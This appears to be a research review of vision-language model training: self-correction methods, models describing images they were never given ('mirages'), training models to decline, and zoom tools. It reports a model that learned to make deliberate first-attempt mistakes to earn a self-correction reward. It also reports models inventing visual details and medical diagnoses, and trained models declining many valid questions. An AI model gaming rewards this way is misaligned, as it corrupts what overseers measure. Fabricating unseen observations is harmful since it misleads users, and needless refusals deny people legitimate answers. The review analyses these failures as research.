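Reward training with GRPO makes wrong solutions less likely, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on filtered solutions doesn't teach the model which steps are wrong. The filtered solutions still contain mistakes, such as misdescribed images, and nothing marks them as such. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) keeps only rationales with verified descriptions and reports fewer hallucinations. This improves the training examples, but it doesn't show the model how to catch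 an error.

### Explaining why an option is wrong

Sharma and colleagues had LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, write its own training data from multiple-choice questions. The model described the image, reasoned about it and picked an option. If the choice was correct, they kept the rationale. They then gave the model the correct answer and asked it to explain why each of the other options was wrong. For a question about which animal is camouflaged in a sandy desert, the model explained in one rationale why the lizard is correct and in another why the polar bear is wrong. They fine-tuned the model on both kinds of text, with the correct answer removed from the prompt, and repeated the cycle six or seven times.

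| Training data | Language questions | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rationales, no image description | 46.4% | 59.6% |
| Correct rationales with a description | 48.3% | 64.6% |
| The same, plus explanations of wrong options | 55.9% | 67.2% |

The explanations added 7.6 points on language questions and 2.6 on commonsense questions. The language scores in the table are consistent with a test set of 211 questions, so the 7.6-point gain is probably 16 more correct answers. The language questions cover figurative language, grammar and reading comprehension, and may depend less on the image than the other questions do.

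More training may also explain some of the gain. With four options per question, each correct rationale comes with three explanations, so the last row could involve four times as many examples as the row above it. Sharma and colleagues did not test adding the same number of correct rationales instead.

The explanations also give the model no practice in deciding whether something is wrong, because the prompt already labels the option as wrong. The wrong options come with the questions, and the model explains them only for questions it has already answered correctly. It therefore learns to explain why distractors are wrong, which may well help it choose between options, but it never has to find a mistake in its own reasoning.

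### Near misses and a single repair

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE What Fails*, use the model's own failures. Their method, CARE, modifies GRPO. From the solutions sampled for a problem, it takes the correct one with the shortest reasoning as an anchor. It then compares the anchor with up to four wrong solutions whose reasoning is most similar to it, judging by the model's hidden states. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $K$ wrong solutions, the advantages are

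$$A_{\text{anchor}} = \sqrt{K}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

In the triangle example, where three of eight solutions were correct, GRPO gave each correct solution +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. CARE would give the anchor +2 and each of the four nearest failures −0.5, then halve the penalties to −0.25 to avoid overly strong corrections. The other three solutions would have no effect.

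CARE also tries to repair one of the near misses. It inserts a message that begins "Your previous reasoning was incorrect" and tells the model to find the failing operation. It then samples one new solution. If the new answer is correct, that solution replaces the failed one in the comparison. The model doesn't get this message during testing.

The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six benchmarks:

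| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 45.1% |
| GRPO | 46.0% |
| GSPO | 49.9% |
| CARE without repair | 49.9% |
| CARE | 50.6% |
| CARE with randomly chosen failures | 43.1% |

CARE scores 4.6 points higher than GRPO, and its repair step accounts for 0.7 of those points. But GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies its limits on change to whole solutions rather than single tokens, does as well as CARE does without the repair step, and it gives near misses no special role. CARE's gain over GRPO therefore doesn't establish that near misses are especially instructive.

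The result with randomly chosen failures is better evidence for using near misses, but it is surprisingly low. With eight samples and at most four failures kept, random selection and near-miss selection must often pick mostly the same ones. If five solutions are wrong, each method leaves out only one. It is hard to see why so small a difference would lower the score by 7.5 points and leave the model worse than before training.

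CARE also doesn't teach the model which step went wrong. It gives the reasoning in failed solutions a weight of zero, so the penalty falls only on the final answer. When Wang and colleagues gave that reasoning some weight, accuracy ended at 46% to 47%, compared with about 50% with a weight of zero. They suggest that penalising the reasoning adds noise, which makes sense because most steps in a near miss may be correct.

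The repair step does show that models can often fix an error once they know there is one. With the message, Qwen2.5-VL-3B repaired 76.6% of the selected failures, compared with 19.3% and 12.8% for two kinds of resampling without it. On a multiple-choice question, however, knowing that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option. The improvement resembles the jump in accuracy that Shi and colleagues saw when a user asked a model to look again, but in CARE an answer checker finds the error and the model only fixes it.

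### Answering the same question twice

A model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it can find errors or only solve problems. In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) had another model alter one influential step in a VLM's reasoning, then let the VLM continue. On MathVista, LLaVA-CoT followed the altered step with words such as "wait", "however" or "check" in 10.4% of responses, and 27.9% of those responses reached the right answer. VL-Rethinker did so in 9.4% of responses, of which 63.8% reached the right answer. The count misses corrections made without comment, but it suggests that these models seldom remarked on the error.

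Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, counted corrections directly. If a model answers twice, its accuracy changes as follows:

$$\text{acc}_2 = \text{acc}_1 + \Delta^{w \to c} - \Delta^{c \to w}$$

Here $\Delta^{w \to c}$ is the share of all questions on which a wrong answer becomes correct, and $\Delta^{c \to w}$ is the share on which a correct answer becomes wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking initially answered 79.8% of questions correctly. Adding "Wait" changed 0.3% of all answers from wrong to correct and 0.2% from correct to wrong, so the model fixed only about one in 67 of its wrong answers. Adding "Alternatively" corrected none and changed 0.3% from correct to wrong.

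Both shares matter because a model can fix errors without noticing them. Suppose it ignores its first answer and solves the problem again, with probability $p$ of success each time. The chance that it changes a wrong answer to a correct one is $(1-p)p$, the same as the chance that it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Corrections are evidence that the model detects its errors only if they outnumber the changes from correct to wrong, and even then the second attempt may be better for other reasons.

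Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to write a complete solution, a marker, and then another complete solution. Useful corrections were rare, so they created more by pairing each first attempt with each second attempt from eight responses, which gave 64 combinations. They chose 16 examples for each update, favouring pairs in which a wrong attempt preceded a correct one.

An early version of the training shows how a model can learn to fake self-correction. It gave a reward of 1 for a wrong attempt followed by a correct one, but only 0.75 for two correct attempts. After about 200 training steps, the model started making mistakes on purpose. In one problem, the ratio of AB to AC is 2:5 and AC is 25. The model calculates that AB is 10, double-checks this and names option B, but then gives D as its first answer and B after the marker.

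To prevent this, Ding and colleagues first trained the model only on its second attempts. Later they included some first attempts too, but only where both attempts were correct or both were wrong. The final model averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7% for GSPO with the same number of solutions per update and 68.6% when they recombined attempts at random. The final model's second attempts were also more accurate than its first.

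That last result doesn't show that the model found errors in its first attempts. The first stage of training improved only the second attempts and held the first ones close to the original model, so a gap would arise even if the model ignored its first attempt. Recombination also paired many second attempts in the training data with first attempts other than the ones they responded to. A simple control would be to replace the first attempt with a solution to an unrelated problem. If the second attempts are just as accurate, the model isn't correcting its first attempts.

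Some outputs look like real corrections. In one example, the model has to count the years in which a line on a chart was above 4%. In its first attempt, it lists 2010 at 4.1% but excludes it as not above 4%. It then writes "Wait, let me recount", goes through only the five years it had already accepted, and answers 5. This recount can't find the error because it leaves out 2010. In the second attempt, the model includes 2010, answers 6, and writes that it missed that year before. That remark correctly identifies the mistake, but one example can't show how often this happens.

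*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that models that learn reflection mainly through longer textual reasoning often rely too much on text and fail to use visual feedback.

### A reminder to check, and practice in checking

Lyu and colleagues tried three remedies for the false sentences they had planted in models' reasoning. The first, strengthening attention to the image, had little effect. With the second, adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence, recovery on natural scenes rose for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points and by 8 on average, though for three of them the gain could have been due to chance.

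The effect varied much more on charts and mathematics. On charts, ERNIE-4.5-VL's recovery rose from 44% to 74%, but Qwen3.6-35B's fell from 83% to 69%. On mathematics, GLM-4.1V-9B's recovery fell from 82% to 68%.

The reminder also caused errors when the planted sentence was true. With the reminder, Qwen3.6-35B answered only 80% of chart questions correctly, and Kimi-VL-A3B 78%. Both models started at 100% because Lyu and colleagues had selected questions that each model got right with the true sentence. Some loss would therefore occur on any repeat, even without the reminder, but a fall of about 20 points is probably too large to be explained this way.

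Lyu and colleagues describe this as over-correction, in which models doubt valid steps. In a published example, however, Qwen3.6-35B confirms the true sentence against the chart and then answers "True", when the question asked for the difference between two values. At least some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the reminder distracting the model from the question.

The third remedy was fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues set aside 750 questions for training and tested on 750 others. One version of each model learned from responses that start with a false sentence, check it against the image and reach the right answer. A control version learned from responses to the same questions that start with a true sentence. They excluded the planted sentence itself from the loss, so the models did not learn to write false statements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

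| Model | Training | After a false sentence | After a false sentence with "Looking at the image" | After a true sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | None | 61.1 | 43.8 | 100 |
| | Control | 69.6 | 63.9 | 88.2 |
| | Recovery | 88.4 | 87.3 | 96.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | None | 70.3 | 54.8 | 100 |
| | Control | 58.8 | 57.2 | 75.5 |
| | Recovery | 85.2 | 82.8 | 93.5 |

Training on recoveries worked well for both models. It also helped them recover from false sentences that began with "Looking at the image", although this phrase did not precede the planted sentences in training. The original models had been much less likely to recover when the phrase was present.

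The comparison with the control somewhat overstates the benefit of recovery training, because the control models often reached the length limit before answering. After a false sentence, InternVL3.5-8B left 135 of 750 responses unfinished with control training and 42 with recovery training. For MiMo-VL-7B, the numbers were 230 and 96. Among finished responses, recovery training led by 11 points for InternVL3.5-8B and 14 for MiMo-VL-7B, a little over half of its lead when unfinished responses are counted as wrong.

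Models may not need to see mistakes in training to improve at recovering from them. The control used ordinary examples of answering from the image, with no planted errors, and still raised InternVL3.5-8B's recovery by 8.5 points, though practice with errors helped much more.

### Telling a check from a routine

The fine-tuning results are good evidence that models can learn to overcome a false statement about an image. It is less certain that they learned to check the statement. A habit learned in training can be a real check if its outcome depends on the image, but the models may have learned something simpler that gives the same answers in these tests.

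The models still did well when the opening sentence was true, so they evidently didn't learn to reject every opening sentence. But they could have learned to ignore that sentence and solve the problem from scratch, which gives the right answer whether it is true or false. They could also have learned to distrust certain words. Most of the false sentences about scenes used "blue", so a model might look more carefully whenever that word appears. The new phrasing can't rule out either possibility, because the false sentence is still in the same place and about the same kinds of facts.

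One way to test whether a model distrusts certain words is to keep the sentence and change the picture. If the model's reasoning starts with "The cap is blue", it should accept the sentence when the photograph shows a blue cap and correct it when the cap is black. A model that reacts only to the wording would treat the sentence the same way in both cases.

Researchers could test whether the model simply starts over by putting the false statement late in a long solution, after several correct steps. A model that checks should correct that statement and keep the earlier work. Researchers could also use the model's own errors and compare how often it corrects them with and without its wrong reasoning in view. If fine-tuning on planted errors teaches a general ability to check, it should narrow the gap between these two rates.

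A correction should also affect what the model does next. Fan and colleagues describe a follow-up test in which they replace an image and then ask the model to double the quantity in question, add one to it, or say whether it passes a threshold. If the old image showed 6 objects and the new one shows 8, a model that has updated its reasoning should double 8 and get 16, while one that has only learned to announce a corrected answer might still double 6.

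*Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) trains models to pick out a doubtful statement, examine the relevant region of the image and then revise. It reports an average reduction in hallucinations of about 7.2%. This is useful, but the reduction could also come from better initial descriptions of the image. Covering the relevant region would test the check more directly. If the model still writes that the image contradicts the statement, its check doesn't depend on that part of the image.

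## What models write when the image is missing

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without attaching them, and the models usually described the images anyway. A 

description is therefore not proof that a model has seen an image. When asked what tissue a histology slide showed, with no slide attached, GPT-5 answered kidney and pointed to the glomeruli and tubules, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and pointed to branching fibres and intercalated discs.

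Asadi and colleagues introduced the term mirage for descriptions of images a model never received, to distinguish them from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model gets details wrong about an input it has received. An answer based on a mirage may still be right if the question contains enough clues.

### Questions sent without their images

The Phantom-0 test consists of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, satellite views, handwriting and number plates. The researchers sent each question without a system prompt, but added "Answer based on the image" to some that could pass for general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

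Averaged over the categories, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time. Teaching notes on the paper from the University of Virginia give rates of 81% for GPT-5.1, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", a common instruction in evaluations, raised most of their rates to between 90% and 100%.

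The rates come from developer APIs. In the companies' own chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. This false line partly justifies assuming that an image exists, but it is a weaker justification for describing one.

Asadi and colleagues used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease. Still, a failed upload in a medical app could produce much the same prompt.

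### Developers' own tests

OpenAI ran a similar test with CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, after removing the charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deception rate of 87% for the older model o3 and 9% for GPT-5's thinking model. While training the newer model, OpenAI had removed important content, such as an image, from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

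The 9% is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's mirage rate of over 60%. Chart questions tend to ask for particular values, which may make a missing chart more obvious than a missing photograph of a bird. The training also covered the situation that the test measures, and what the model learned may not carry over to other kinds of question.

The improvement didn't last, either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) splits the test by how strictly the prompt fixes the form of the answer:

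| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized instructions such as "Only output an integer" over declining to answer. That is plausible, because such an instruction leaves no permitted way to report that the chart is missing. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules.

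Anthropic also tests for this problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders.

Newer models still answer when the right image is missing. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, with the right image, a black image or an image from another question. The overall mirage rates were 57.3% to 75.0%, but these include the quarter of inputs that had the right image and couldn't count as mirages. Among the other inputs, the rates were 76% to 100%. Unlike the Phantom-0 rates, these depend on whether a model answers at all, so they don't show how often it invented visual details.

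### How much of a score survives without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames, and computed a mirage score for each pair:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Without seeing the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level subjects. Its accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 76.0% when it had the images, so its mirage score, the share of accuracy it kept without them, is 63%. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy.

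Guessing inflates these mirage scores. Asadi and colleagues describe the MMMU-Pro questions as having four options, so a model that relied entirely on the images to reach 76% would still get about 25% by guessing without them, for a mirage score of 33%. Subtracting 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its score from 63% to 45%. Guessing inflates scores more on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because they used only yes-or-no questions from it. A model that was right 80% of the time with images and guessed at random without them would score 63%.

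The prompts probably raised the scores as well. They required the models to select an answer, which left no room to say that the image was missing. They also named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming it improved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. The researchers suspect that models have learned the patterns of public benchmarks and perhaps some of the test questions.

Even so, 48% is far above chance, and the makers of MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. To get a fairer comparison, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. They call this method B-Clean. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the mirage scores worked out from their counts:

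| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 52.3 |
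| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 23.2 |

These counts contradict the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points when they were added. Its gain also exceeded its image-free accuracy on MicroVQA.

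The last column has the study's best evidence that models do use images. None of the three models had answered the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, yet with images they got 67% to 73% right, far above chance. On MicroVQA, they scored about the same as guessing among five options would give. The models may be unable to answer the remaining questions there from the image, but some of those questions may also be unusually hard or have a wrong answer key.

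B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but the share of questions answerable from text may be smaller. If three models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could answer from text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with no vision encoder on ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 training questions with the images removed. On a held-out test set, the model outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model can't have memorised the benchmark before this training, because its developers released it about nine months before ReXVQA came out.

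The radiologists had to read the X-rays, while the model had been trained on 100,000 answers to similar questions. For example, if the correct option in a certain type of question tends to be worded more cautiously than the others, a model can learn that pattern without knowing anything about the patient. The result therefore exposes a serious flaw in the benchmark, but it is little evidence of whether the leading models relied on the same patterns, because they hadn't gone through this training and they scored lower.

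The small model's explanations are more relevant to whether visual reasoning is genuine. Asadi and colleagues found them comparable to, and sometimes indistinguishable from, the reference explanations and those of leading models. The small model couldn't receive images, so its visual observations can only imitate the text it learned from. A reader therefore can't tell from a convincing visual explanation alone whether the model saw an image.

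### When models know that they are guessing

Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy on all three benchmarks was lower than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. Of 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 and better in 5. They infer that a model behaving as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing.

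Inventing an image may help the model answer correctly. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that a model without an image answers as though it had the most likely image for the question. Suppose a question mentions an elderly patient who fell and became confused a week later, and asks what the head scan shows. Describing a typical scan for such a patient, with blood between the brain and the skull, may make the model more likely to give the right diagnosis. The description would then contribute to the answer, even though it would be false as a report of what the model saw. Deleting the invented description before the model answers would test this.

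Accuracy could have dropped simply because the extra instruction also required GPT-5.1 to write out its reason, or because that instruction contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still referred to an image. The comparison also covers only one model.

### Why a missing image says little about a present one

A model that invents an image when it has none may still use a real one carefully. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. Ben-Levi and colleagues labeled responses for their probes by whether the answer was the same with and without the image, but a model can use the image and still give the same answer. Shi and colleagues swapped images and found that models can read the new one when a user asks them to.

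Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation of why models behave so badly without an image. Ordinary training examples always come with the right picture, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would write without one. They also calculate how much a model gains from looking. If $A$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image, the best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model overall by

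$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignore}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the information the image adds to the question. If the question leaves two answers equally likely and the image settles which is right, using the image lowers the average loss by 0.69. If the wording already makes one of them 90% likely, using the image lowers the loss by only 0.33. Training on guessable questions therefore does less to teach a model to use images. The same should hold for reward training that scores only the final answer.

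### Medical models after reward training

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) looked for this effect in medicine. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions of it that other researchers had trained by RL, one on medical text and one on medical images with questions. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks with the right image, with a plain grey image and with a random image from the same benchmark.

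RL with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%. But giving the model the wrong image changed only 39.8% of its answers after training, down from 48.2% before. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more accurate and less dependent on images. The accuracy gain is only nine answers out of 400, so it could be due to chance, and accuracy fell on two of the benchmarks.

The two benchmarks on which accuracy rose show quite different patterns:

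| Benchmark | Training | Right image | Grey image | Wrong image | Answers changed by wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | None | 50% | 29% | 25% | 63% |
| | RL with images | 57% | 48% | 44% | 55% |
| VQA-RAD | None | 54% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| | RL with images | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |

On PMC-VQA, training raised accuracy by 7 points with the right image and by 19 points with either the grey image or the wrong one. The model had trained on PMC-VQA questions and evidently learned to guess many of the answers from the text, much as the text-only radiology model did. This is good evidence that reward training can teach shortcuts even when every training question comes with its image.

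On VQA-RAD, the model changed fewer answers after training when it got the wrong image. Zafar and colleagues read this as a collapse in its sensitivity to images. But the wrong image lowered its accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 points before training. This gap must come from the image, not from better text shortcuts as they suggest, because the text is the same whichever image accompanies it and they ran the models without randomness. If these questions all had yes-or-no answers, the wrong image turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into correct ones. Before training, the figures would have been 26 and 17. The trained model changed its answer less often, but when it did, the answer it gave with the right image was more likely to be the correct one.

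The version trained only on text scored 65% on pathology questions with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary of the study, treats the correct image as a distraction for this model. But with 100 questions, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points higher with the wrong images to 5 points higher with the right ones, so there may be no real effect.

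Zafar and colleagues also looked for visual observations in the models' reasoning that weren't in the question, such as the location or shape of a lesion, and found them in 68% to 74% of responses. For the model trained with images, 60.9% of the answers with such observations stayed the same when the image changed, compared with 60.2% of all its answers. The observations therefore didn't indicate that the answer depended on the image.

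In one example, the question was whether the liver was normal, but the image was a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The model trained with images wrote that it couldn't tell from a chest X-ray. The model trained on text also wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but then described the liver as normal in size and density.

### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training models on 3,000 questions, each paired separately with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The models learned to answer when given the right image and to decline otherwise. Before this, a separate stage trained the small network between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with their images.

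GPT-5.5 compared each response with a caption of the image the model had received. A response did not count as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or correctly described the wrong image. Even by this more lenient measure, the ten models produced mirages on 45% to 88% of the questions without a proper image before training, and on 3% to 18% after. GPT-5.5 labeled more responses as mirages than human labelers did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

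For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate before training was 74% with a black image, 38% with a wrong image from the same field and 24% with one from another field. The model was much less likely to invent things when given a real image, even the wrong one, which is another reason not to infer from mirages that models ignore their images. Training reduced the rate to 0.4% on black images, but it was still 24% on wrong images from the same field. Telling one chest X-ray from another requires much closer inspection than recognizing a black image.

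In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ahmed and colleagues left out the matching stage and varied the training examples. The first three columns of figures are mirage rates:

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Declined with the right image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
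| Right images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct images made the model more accurate but also made it produce mirages almost every time. This may be partly a matter of style, because the fine-tuned models tend to answer in a word or two, which leaves no room to describe the wrong image or remark on it. Instructing the untrained model to answer directly had a similar effect, raising its overall mirage rate from 45% to 90%. This resembles what happened to GPT-5.2 under strict output rules. After the full training, the same instruction made little difference (14% without it and 16% with it).

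Training the model to refuse in general didn't help much either, as the third row shows. It had to be trained on the same questions paired with images that didn't support an answer. These images didn't need careful selection, since random ones worked as well.

The drawback is that trained models also decline some questions when they have the right image. Across four training runs with the full method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 3.5% to 25% of these valid questions, and the runs with the fewest mirages declined most often. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the model declined 44%, and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when necessary cut its mirage rate to 7%, but it then declined 38% of valid questions.

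The refusals seem to depend on the image. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images, a model with the full training refused to answer more and more often, from 29% of the time to 63%. But the training didn't make the model better at reading the images it accepted. Its accuracy on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

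## Whether zooming in affects the answer or improves perception

A model that crops and enlarges part of an image gives better evidence that it looked at the image than a model that only describes it, because the crop at least comes from the image. But the crop doesn't show that the model then used it.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Thinking with images* presented o3 and o4-mini as the company's first models to work on images within their chain of thought. They could crop, zoom and rotate a picture without a separate specialised model, and OpenAI promised more thorough, accurate and reliable analysis. It reported 95.7% accuracy on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. It also warned that the models sometimes made redundant tool calls and could misread an image even when the calls were helpful.

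Researchers soon trained open models to do the same, including DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) argues that explicit zooming lets users see which region an answer is based on, but this is true only if the model actually uses that region to answer.

### How a zoom works

To zoom, the model writes the corners of a box and the number of the image to crop. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a setup for Qwen3-VL in which coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, the box from (500, 400) to (550, 460) covers 200 by 180 pixels. Once the model has the crop, it can answer, crop the photograph again, or zoom further into the crop. The original photograph stays in the context.

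Zooming can help because models usually shrink large images before encoding them. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image reduced to 448 by 448 pixels, which becomes 256 visual tokens. An object in a three-by-three-token region gets 9 of them. If a zoom tool returns that region at 448 by 448 pixels, the object gets 256 tokens, about 28 times as many.

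### What a correct zoom adds

Ge and colleagues measured how much zooming in on the right place helps by choosing the crops themselves, using the known positions of the objects. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models first saw the V* photographs with one-seventeenth of the original pixels and answered 48–59% of the questions correctly. Zooming in on the right place raised this to 91–95%.

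Most of the benefit of zooming came from enlarging the region, not from restoring lost detail. For each question that a model got right only after zooming, the researchers enlarged the same region of the shrunken image, which adds tokens but no detail. This corrected the answers to 69% to 73% of these questions on V*, while enlarging a random region of the same size corrected at most 7%. At full resolution, where zooming can't add any pixels, it still raised the accuracy of the two Qwen models by 11 to 15 points.

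New detail mattered more on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, than on V*. With the same degree of shrinking, about half of the rescued questions on TextVQA needed new detail, compared with about 23% on V*. These shares are upper limits, because enlarging the shrunken region further could also fix some of the questions.

Zooming in on the right region therefore improves perception, though it also made some correct answers wrong. On the heavily shrunken images, however, the boxes that the models themselves predicted covered the target in only 19% to 62% of questions.

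### Where the models' own crops land

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, introduced the phrase "illusion of thinking with images" for zooms that look like careful inspection but contribute little to the answer. Their main example is DeepEyes, which answered 89.1% of V* questions correctly although its visual actions were only 57% accurate.

Wang and colleagues define the second figure as the share of a reference region's area that the crop covers, not the share of crops that were right. A crop of the entire photograph would score 100%, while a tight crop could score poorly and still show enough to answer the question. Liu and colleagues report that DeepEyes's crops average 0.7% of the image on V*, so this measure may somewhat understate how useful those crops are.

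Liu and colleagues had people judge whether DeepEyes's crops contained enough information to answer the V* questions. They judged the crops sufficient for 56% of the questions overall, but for 86% of those about the attributes of one object and only 10% of those about how two objects are positioned. DeepEyes usually makes a single small crop, which is unlikely to show two objects that are far apart. Yet it answered 87% of the position questions correctly, so it must have answered most of them from the full image or by guessing.

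Wang and colleagues blame rewards that depend only on the outcome, and propose a training method called Visual Rationale Learning (ViRL). They collected about 200,000 examples, used a detector to mark the region that holds the evidence, and kept 8,000 questions that seemed to require a close look. During training, ViRL compares each crop with the marked region. The overlap $u$ is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together, and the crop's reward is

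$$R_{\text{crop}} = R_{\text{base}} \cdot \text{sign}(u - h_0) + \eta \left\lfloor \frac{\max(0,\, u - h_0)}{\Delta h} \right\rfloor$$

A crop receives a reward of $R_{\text{base}}$ if its overlap exceeds the threshold $h_0$ and a penalty of the same size if it falls short. The second term adds a bonus of $\eta$ for every further step of $\Delta h$. Suppose the marked region measures 100 by 100 pixels and the threshold is 0.3. A crop of 200 by 200 pixels around it has an overlap of 0.25 and is penalized, although it contains the whole region. A crop of 120 by 120 pixels has an overlap of 0.69, and with steps of 0.1 it receives three bonuses. ViRL averages these rewards over the crops, subtracts a penalty for excessive zooming, and adds the result to the rewards for the answer and the format.

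ViRL also changes how much credit each crop gets for the solution's outcome by multiplying the solution's advantage by a factor that depends on the crop. With factors of 1.5 and 0.5, for instance, a good crop in a solution with an advantage of +1 would get +1.5 and a bad crop would get +0.5. If the advantage were −1, the good crop would get −0.5 and the bad crop would get −1.5. A bad crop in a successful solution is therefore still encouraged, but less than a good one.

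The method clearly improved the crops on V*:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct answers | Reference region covered | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 28.2% | 2.65 |
| ViRL without separate credit for crops | 88.9% | 78.2% | 1.17 |
| ViRL | 90.4% | 87.3% | 1.04 |

The reward for overlap affected the model's answers much less than its zooming. When Wang and colleagues removed that reward, the model practically stopped zooming but still answered 87.6% of questions correctly. ViRL scored 19 points higher than the untrained model, and training without the reward achieved about 16 of those points. The remaining difference is about five questions out of 191.

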